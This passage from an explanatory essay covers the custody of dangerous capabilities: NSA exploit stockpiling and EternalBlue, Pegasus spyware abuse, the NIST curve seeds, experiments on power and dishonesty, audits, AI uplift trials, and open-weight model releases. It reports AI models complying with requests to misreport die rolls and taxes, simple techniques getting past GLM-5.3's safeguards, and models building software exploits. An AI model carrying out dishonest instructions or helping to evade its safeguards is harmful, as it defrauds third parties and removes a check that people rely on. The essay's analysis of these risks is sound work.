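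The board's members have rival interests, as Madison would have liked, but the NSA, which is probably the largest user of such flaws, runs its secretariat. Agencies can also exempt some flaws from review altogether, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner or a supplier forbids disclosure. Outsiders can check very little. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which agencies had first submitted in earlier years, but it did not report how many the government kept secret.

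### EternalBlue

The most expensive known failure of this kind of secrecy began with EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of a theft. Former officials told the newspaper that it had produced valuable intelligence. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got it.

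On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

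The NSA was only partly to blame. WannaCry hit computers whose owners had not installed a patch released almost two months earlier, and NotPetya also had other ways to spread. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, owners would have had more time to patch, though some would still have done nothing. The agency's main error was to act as if no one else would ever get the tool.

A custodian can also lose control of a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers whom others have linked to China were using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the hackers might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

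### How soon others find the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret is of limited use if others can find it themselves. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 secret hacking tools from a private research group. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, phone software and other programs. It estimated that a second person independently finds 15 to 20 per cent of such flaws within a year.

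The gap matters most for flaws that an agency keeps for a long time. If others have a chance r of finding a given flaw in any one year, their chance of finding it within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t, the same formula that gives the chance of at least one misuse among many holders.

If an agency kept one flaw secret for five years, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue, the chance that someone else would find it would be 25 per cent at RAND's rate and between 56 and 67 per cent at the rates in *Taking Stock*. If t is instead the number of flaws, the same formula gives the chance that others find at least one of them within a year.

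| What the agency keeps | RAND: 5.7% a year | *Taking Stock*, low: 15% a year | *Taking Stock*, high: 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw for one year | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| One flaw for five years | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| Ten flaws for one year | 44% | 80% | 89% |

These figures assume that the rate stays constant and discoveries are independent. RAND's figure is probably too low because RAND could count only discoveries that became public. It would have missed a rival spy agency that found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that people had reported for repair, which may be easier to find than those spies keep secret, so their figure may be too high.

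Both studies also predate AI models that can search software for flaws. If many people can run such a model on the same program, they will probably find the same flaws sooner, so keeping a flaw secret will give an advantage for less time. That strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, provided that the software's maker can fix them quickly.

### Spyware sold to approved governments

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus that can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. The company sells it only to government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, so both the company and the ministry have approved every customer.

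Researchers have documented abuse of Pegasus, spyware sold by NSO Group, since 2016, when the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 journalists and Amnesty International investigated a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs of an infection or an attempt on 37. NSO denied that it was a list of targets.

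Democratic governments have also abused spyware. Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were presumably genuine suspects, but the targets also included opposition politicians. Almost any vetting process would have approved the buyer, an elected government in the European Union.

Court records show that NSO had disconnected ten customers over abuse. A developer has the same power to cut off users under structured access, and the same conflict of interest, because a seller that cuts off a government loses its fees. Outsiders who examined victims' phones found most of the publicly known abuse.

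The United States added NSO to an export blacklist in November 2021, which restricted its access to American technology. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security or human rights risks. WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 users. A judge found the company liable in December 2024, and the following May a jury awarded WhatsApp roughly $168 million in damages. In October 2025 the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed, and it also confirmed that month that American investors had bought control of the company.

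Governments have not been consistent since then. In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which makes a rival program called Predator. Two months later a Greek court convicted four people over the use of Predator against politicians and journalists. Legal action has been slow, and most of it has been against the sellers rather than the officials who chose the targets.

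### A suspicion that proved wrong

This record gives people good reason to suspect intelligence agencies, but a reasonable suspicion can still be mistaken. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help secure much of the internet. Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary number from which anyone could recalculate part of the equation. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Critics feared that the agency had tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

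People had grounds to suspect the NSA. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, distinguishes that proven case from the unexplained seeds. The usual story about the seeds, which was hard to believe and impossible to check, was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them from a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

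The story was also wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers, using Claude, showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the date and time. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed the result.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains why this makes a backdoor so unlikely. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it required the freedom to choose among about 2^70 seeds. The real procedure allowed far fewer. There are about 63 million seconds in two years, or roughly 2^26, so that is how many starting times the NSA could have chosen from in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda generously allowed it a further choice among the first 16 suitable results from each, which gives

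2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30

That is about a billion options, a trillion times fewer than the method needed. The procedure also yields about as many valid seeds that the NSA did not publish as ones it did, and nobody knows why it skipped them. The allowance of 16 is meant to cover these omissions.

The finding explains how the NSA chose the seeds, but it cannot show that the underlying mathematics will always hold. The weaknesses that two AI developers reported in December 2026 were in other, unnamed cryptography. Most specialists had already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged public confidence in systems that were sound. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) also describes how the lack of an answer gradually weakened trust.

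Writing down the procedure in 2000 would have taken almost no effort and prevented 26 years of doubt. People had good reason to want an explanation, though they guessed wrong about what it would be. A calculation that anyone could repeat finally settled the question, so nobody had to trust the NSA or Anthropic.

### Comparing the failures

The custodians in these cases had safeguards, but each safeguard was designed for a different problem from the one that occurred.

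| Failure | Example | Safeguard in place | Why it failed | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Anthrax letters, if the FBI is right | Only authorised staff could reach the spores | The attacker was authorised | An engineer misuses a model or leaks its weights |
| Accident | Brucellosis in Lanzhou | Disinfection | The disinfectant had expired | A model gets out of a badly sealed test |
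| Theft | EternalBlue | Secrecy | A copy was enough | A spy copies the weights |
| Approved customer | Pegasus | Export licence and contract | The customer chose the targets | An agency turns a hosted model on critics |

Some remedies for one failure make another worse. Secrecy protects a tool from thieves, but it also hides abuse by the people who hold it. Giving more people access makes it more likely that someone will notice wrongdoing, but also that someone will make a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that insiders can bypass the verification and monitoring that restrain ordinary users. A developer needs two-person approvals and screening, like those that protect nuclear weapons, to guard against insiders, but these would do little to stop abuse by a customer like the Polish government.

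Nobody can rank these failures by how often they occur, because some are harder to detect than others, and the least reported may simply be the hardest to detect. A laboratory infection makes someone ill, but the theft of a hacking tool may stay hidden until somebody publishes or uses the tool, and spyware is designed to keep its victims unaware of it.

Using a stolen pathogen also takes much more skill than using stolen software, because someone still has to grow and spread it. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help them finish. In another, on biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. WannaCry used EternalBlue four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published it.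 The theft of EternalBlue is therefore a closer precedent than the anthrax letters for the theft of a model that finds and exploits software flaws.

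## Experiments on power, temptation and oversight

Many custodians have abused their power, but the historical record seldom shows why. Power may corrupt people who were honest when they received it, or dishonest people may be the ones who seek it. Limits on power would help if power corrupts, and better screening would help if it attracts dishonest people. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving people power at random.

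### Giving people power at random

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) studied business students at a Swiss university in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders, each with either one or three followers, decided once how to divide money with them. A leader could keep the default split, share more equally, or gain 50 extra points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

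About 39 per cent of the leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice. The share was 61 per cent among those with three followers, 59 per cent among those with a fourth option, and 78 per cent among those with both.

The experiment defined "power" narrowly. The extra option was also more tempting because it tripled the possible gain. Three followers split the loss of 60 points, so each lost only 20, and leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. The owner of a widely used AI model would be in a similar position, with much to gain from harming each user slightly.

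The second experiment tested whether people live up to their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. Then 168 of them led groups for 15 rounds, and 72 of these leaders, picked at random, gained more followers after five rounds and the extra option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those without added power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

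Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone, but Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone rather than varying it, so something else about these leaders may explain the difference.

The leaders were about 21 years old, anonymous, safe from punishment and able to act without anyone's help. Their behaviour is therefore most relevant to an executive or engineer at an AI company who can use a model alone and unseen. It is less relevant to a minister whose decisions leave a paper trail, and least relevant to a general, who needs other people to obey. But their behaviour is a reason to give little weight to what any of these people promised before they had power.

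### Famous studies that did not hold up

Several better-known studies of power are much weaker evidence. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners, and some guards became cruel. Thibault Le Texier, who examined the archives, reported in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the role alone made anyone cruel.

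A 2010 study of "power posing" with 42 participants reported that two minutes in an expansive posture raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A team led by Eva Ranehill repeated it with 200 participants and found neither effect. In 2016 Dana Carney, who led the original study, said she no longer believed the effects were real.

A 2006 study reported that people who recalled a time when they had power became worse at seeing other people's points of view. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, did not find that effect across 20 groups of students and an online sample. Bendahan and colleagues had cited the 2006 study to help explain why power corrupts. The failed replication weakens their explanation but not their own results, which came from giving people real control over real money.

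### Who wants the job

If dishonest people are drawn to positions of power, a government could have bad custodians even if power changed nobody. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found this pattern in India. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher numbers. An honest student's rolls would add up to 147 on average. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals so high that an honest person would reach them only about once in a hundred attempts.

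Students who reported above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That difference was only weakly significant, but the link was clearer when Hanna and Wang used the students' exact totals.

They also gave the task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had tracked through surprise visits. Nurses with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. The task thus predicted at least one kind of real misconduct, which direct questions about bribery did not. Selecting the students with the highest ability would not have made the applicant pool more honest either. An agency that vets AI staff through examinations and interviews could easily miss dishonest applicants.

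In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern among students of law, economics and political science. Each of the 862 participants silently guessed the result of 40 computerised die rolls, saw each result, and then reported the guess. Correct guesses earned money. If a student reports Y correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which that student cheated is

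6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

An honest student would guess about 6.7 rolls correctly, which gives an estimated cheat rate of zero. A student who claims 20 correct guesses has an estimated rate of 40 per cent. On average, students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated in 36 per cent of rounds, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

Barfort and colleagues think money explains part of the gap. Danish public jobs pay less than private ones, and the students who cared most about pay were both less honest and less interested in public service. When the researchers asked the students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. A government that raises salaries to compete with AI companies might therefore hire engineers who are more skilled but somewhat less honest.

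The contrast between India and Denmark suggests that corruption sustains itself. If people expect officials to take bribes, those who want bribes will apply, whereas an honest and modestly paid service will deter them. On this view, a country with honest institutions would find it easier to staff a new agency for dangerous AI with honest people, and a corrupt country could not solve its corruption by setting up another agency.

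Later studies complicate this account. In 2018, Transparency International ranked Russia 138th of 180 countries and India 78th, with higher numbers meaning more perceived corruption. But *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) found that Moscow students who wanted public jobs cheated and bribed less than those who wanted private ones. At a regional Russian university, aspiring civil servants bribed less but cheated more. In Ukraine, *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) found that law students who hoped to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were more willing to cheat or bribe than those heading for private practice.

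A national corruption ranking therefore does not show who will apply for a particular job. Gans-Morse and colleagues suggest that greedy Russians may expect to make more money in business, or that officials become corrupt only after they join. They also acknowledge that the universities they studied may be unusually honest, and that some students may believe in the state's aims. If officials become corrupt on the job, screening recruits to an AI ministry will do little good, and supervision matters more.

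Differences in honesty between countries may still be larger than differences between people who choose different careers. *Public sector honesty and corruption* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and Yair, 2022) used field experiment data with 17,303 observations of public and private workers in 40 countries, and concluded that honesty in the public sector depends on the wider society.

Even in Denmark, selection was far from a guarantee of honesty. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 17 to 23 per cent of all the students cheated almost every time. Someone who lies for small sums would not necessarily sell a model's weights, but an employer who picked ten of these students at random would have an 84 to 93 per cent chance of getting at least one who cheated that often.

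The student studies also measured which jobs students wanted, not who was hired. AI companies recruit worldwide and offer much higher pay than the Danish state, along with a sense of mission, so neither the Indian nor the Danish pattern clearly applies to them. Armies differ again because conscripts do not choose to join.

### Telling a machine to cheat

People entrusted with powerful AI can have it do the dishonest part of a task. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. Some reported the results themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

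| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues argue that people want to see themselves as honest, and that someone who tells a machine to seek profit can avoid spelling out the lie. They had not expected honesty to drop to 75 per cent among participants who wrote exact rules. The rates were almost the same in the first experiment, with 597 people, and the second, with 801 people who could choose whether to use the machine.

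The second half of the research compared how often people and AI models carry out dishonest instructions. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about as often with people as with machines. When asked for complete dishonesty, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. In a similar task, which involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60 per cent of such requests. Human assistants complied with only 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money.

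This is some evidence for Davidson and colleagues' fear, raised in their work on AI-enabled coups, that replacing staff with AI removes people who might refuse an order. Suppose a fraud needs the help of five clerks. If each independently has a 40 per cent chance of complying, all five will comply about 1 per cent of the time. If one AI system does all five jobs and complies with 95 per cent of such requests, the fraud will nearly always go ahead.

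Real subordinates are less independent, and they may lose much more than a few cents by refusing. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to give what they were told was the strongest electric shock. Some may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but a partial repeat in 2009 also found high obedience. A soldier who could be court-martialed for refusing has even more reason to comply.

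Safeguards reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best. To rely on such bans, developers would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a separate ban for it. Anyone with the model's weights could also leave the ban out.

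The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The safeguards worked best on GPT-4, the oldest model, so newer models were not automatically safer. The findings about people should last longer. They suggest that an agency should require its officials to state exactly what an AI system may do, instead of giving it only a target such as more arrests or lower costs.

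### Audits with real money at stake

The experiments so far involved small sums and no risk of being caught. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied actual theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

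To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. After allowing for normal waste, Olken counted the gap between the cost officials had reported and the estimated cost as missing money. It averaged 24 per cent across all the villages.

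The certainty of an audit reduced missing money by eight percentage points. Together with the overall average, this implies a fall from about 28 to about 20 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the theft continued. The auditors mostly found faulty procedure, which could not prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was probably embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting.

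Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. An audit can move misconduct to places auditors are not looking, so a developer that knows inspectors will check its model's security might neglect something they do not measure.

Olken also tried to get villagers to watch the officials. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure noticeably reduced the total amount missing.

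The details partly explain this failure. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not theft of materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise give the forms to their supporters. The public would be in a similar position with an AI company, since an individual user would notice a wrongful charge but has little reason to investigate who can access the model's weights.

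Brazil has tested audits on a much larger scale by choosing municipalities through a public lottery and examining how they spent federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely. It attributes most of the reduction to officials' fear of penalties other than losing an election.

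Corruption fell by 8 per cent in the Brazilian study, but by nearly 30 per cent, or eight percentage points, in Olken's Indonesian study. The studies also measured different effects, because Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, while Brazilian officials had already been audited and faced only some chance of another audit.

These are the experiments that apply most directly to a ministry, because the participants were real officials with real money to steal. They apply less well to an army or intelligence agency, which would rarely let auditors announce their findings in public. An AI company is somewhere in between. Auditors could compare its records of what its computers ran with the computing power it used, much as Olken compared receipts with roads. But the theft of a model would be harder to detect than the theft of gravel, which leaves a thinner road, because copying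 a model leaves the original unchanged.

Cutting the probability of a catastrophe by 30 per cent would leave 70 per cent of the risk. Audits of a very dangerous capability would therefore need to work much better than either programme did, or other safeguards would have to back them up.

### What unskilled people can do with AI

The case for restricting access to a model depends partly on whether it gives unskilled people abilities they would otherwise lack. Randomised trials test this by comparing a group that uses AI and the internet with a control group that uses the internet alone. The difference between the groups' results is one measure of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

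*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial with 153 novices that Chan and colleagues described. The trial ran in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about five in the control group (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold improvement from the models of that time, but not a doubling.

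AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where Chan and colleagues reported the fourfold gain in accuracy, also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90 per cent of the participants said safeguards gave them little trouble. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group, but each group had only about ten people.

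Together, the trials suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the manual skill. The need for manual skill gives some protection against amateurs, but less against people with laboratory training who lack specialist knowledge, and none of these trials recruited such people. The models tested are also about eighteen months old, and the results set no upper limit on what newer models can do.

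Hacking involves no hands-on step comparable to laboratory work. If a model can break into a system by itself, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, its user only needs to be able to ask. Whether the model complies then matters more than how well it teaches, so refusal tests like those of Köbis and colleagues are more informative about this risk than a trial of novices.

### Acting alone in a group

No well-known experiment has directly tested the unilateralist's curse by giving well-meaning people different information about a risky step that any one of them could take. The closest evidence comes from auctions. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (1983), Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked business students to bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, guessing $5.13, but the winning bidders were too optimistic and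 bid an average of $10.01.

The bidders wanted money for themselves, but the curse concerns people who share a goal. People who know that a mistake would hurt everyone might hesitate more, or consult one another first. An experimenter could test this cheaply by letting any member of a group trigger a gain or loss for everyone, and varying the size of the group and whether members could talk.

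## What happened when AI models were released to everyone

A developer that publishes a model's weights trusts everyone who can download them, including people it would have turned away as customers. Open releases are the nearest thing to an experiment in trusting the public with AI, but a poor one, because nobody knows who all the users are or can observe what would have happened if the same model had stayed private.

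### GPT-2 and the LLaMA leak

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released the others in May, August and November while outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

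When OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The best-known abuse was a demonstration by a Harvard student, Max Weiss, who used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and he then withdrew them. GPT-2 could therefore do what OpenAI feared, but few people seem to have wanted to use it that way. The staged release probably doesn't explain the lack of harm, since anyone could have used the graduates' copy from August.

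In February 2023, Meta tried a narrower release with LLaMA, a much stronger language model, giving the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Approving recipients gave almost no protection, because one leaked copy was enough to make the weights public.

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that criminals could use the leaked model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. By then hobbyists had got it running on laptops, Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions, and some users had built sexually explicit chatbots. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. No public investigation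 has tied a wave of fraud or malware to the leak. But Meta openly released a successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, and after that nobody could separate the effects of the leak from those of the release.

### What a release adds

Criminals were already sending spam and writing malware before LLaMA leaked, so a count of later crimes would not show how much the leak contributed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the risk a release adds, or its marginal risk. One of its examples is a model that finds flaws in software.

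1. **The threat.** The analyst names the misuse and the people who might attempt it. Here, anyone from a lone hacker to a state could use the model to find flaws and break in.
2. **Existing means.** Attackers already had "fuzzers", programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes, and free kits for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them.
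3. **Existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Added harm.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in finding flaws with open models. A hosted model is easier to monitor, but its developer may still struggle to tell a thief from a security tester, because both ask for the same thing.
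5. **The cost of defending.** Models can also improve fuzzers and watch systems for signs of attack, and defenders have better access to their own systems than intruders do.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The estimate assumes that defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that stronger models do not upset the offence–defence balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models could run on a phone and let people without skill produce them in bulk. There were already victims. The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one had covered the steps well enough to support a conclusion.

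By late 2026 the low estimate for software flaws was out of date. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes a test on the Firefox browser, whose programmers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that needed one click from the victim, for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The third step counts these fixes as a defence, but attackers can also use them as a guide.

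A closed model might do the same work, but its developer can refuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

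The framework also misses how risk accumulates when developers apply it to one release after another. Once people have downloaded GLM-5.3, an equally capable open model adds almost no risk, and a slightly better one adds only a little. But ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total, even though each looked minor to its developer compared with the last. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their steps can settle a release decision, because the steps leave out unforeseen dangers and the benefits of openness.

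### Kimi K3 and its filtered successor

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. The company conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in the days before the weights came out.

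*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated break-in on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on 20 on average. The simulated network had no one defending it, so a real company would be harder to attack.

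These scores probably overstate how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from a closed model than from K3. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results from its own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

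| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that breaking into software depends on understanding software, and Moonshot was trying to make the model a better programmer. Another is that cuts to the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top.

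Filtering has worked better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK institute trained models from scratch without documents on dual-use biology. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the omitted material. But they could use the same information when it was in the prompt. Such a filter would hinder a novice more than a trained biologist, who knows which documents to supply.

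As DeepSeek's score shows, Moonshot's filter protects people only if its competitors filter too. An attacker who wants the best open hacking model can download V4.1-Flash instead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models always match closed ones after some months, defenders have those months to prepare. Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. Epoch AI has separate indexes for general ability and hacking. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses hacking exercises and simulated networks.

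| What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3 when its weights came out (Raschka) | 95 days |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out on 4 November (Raschka) | 64 days |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
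| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. About 100 days passed between the release of K3's weights and K3.1 Pro's. If the next open leader takes as long, the present lag will reach 164 days before it shrinks, and will have averaged 114 days. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so their real lead is longer than any of these figures.

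All the estimates for hacking are well under the 18 months that Hassabis mentioned in July. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests and a different model. AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3's exploit scores suggest that at least one open model came close within months.

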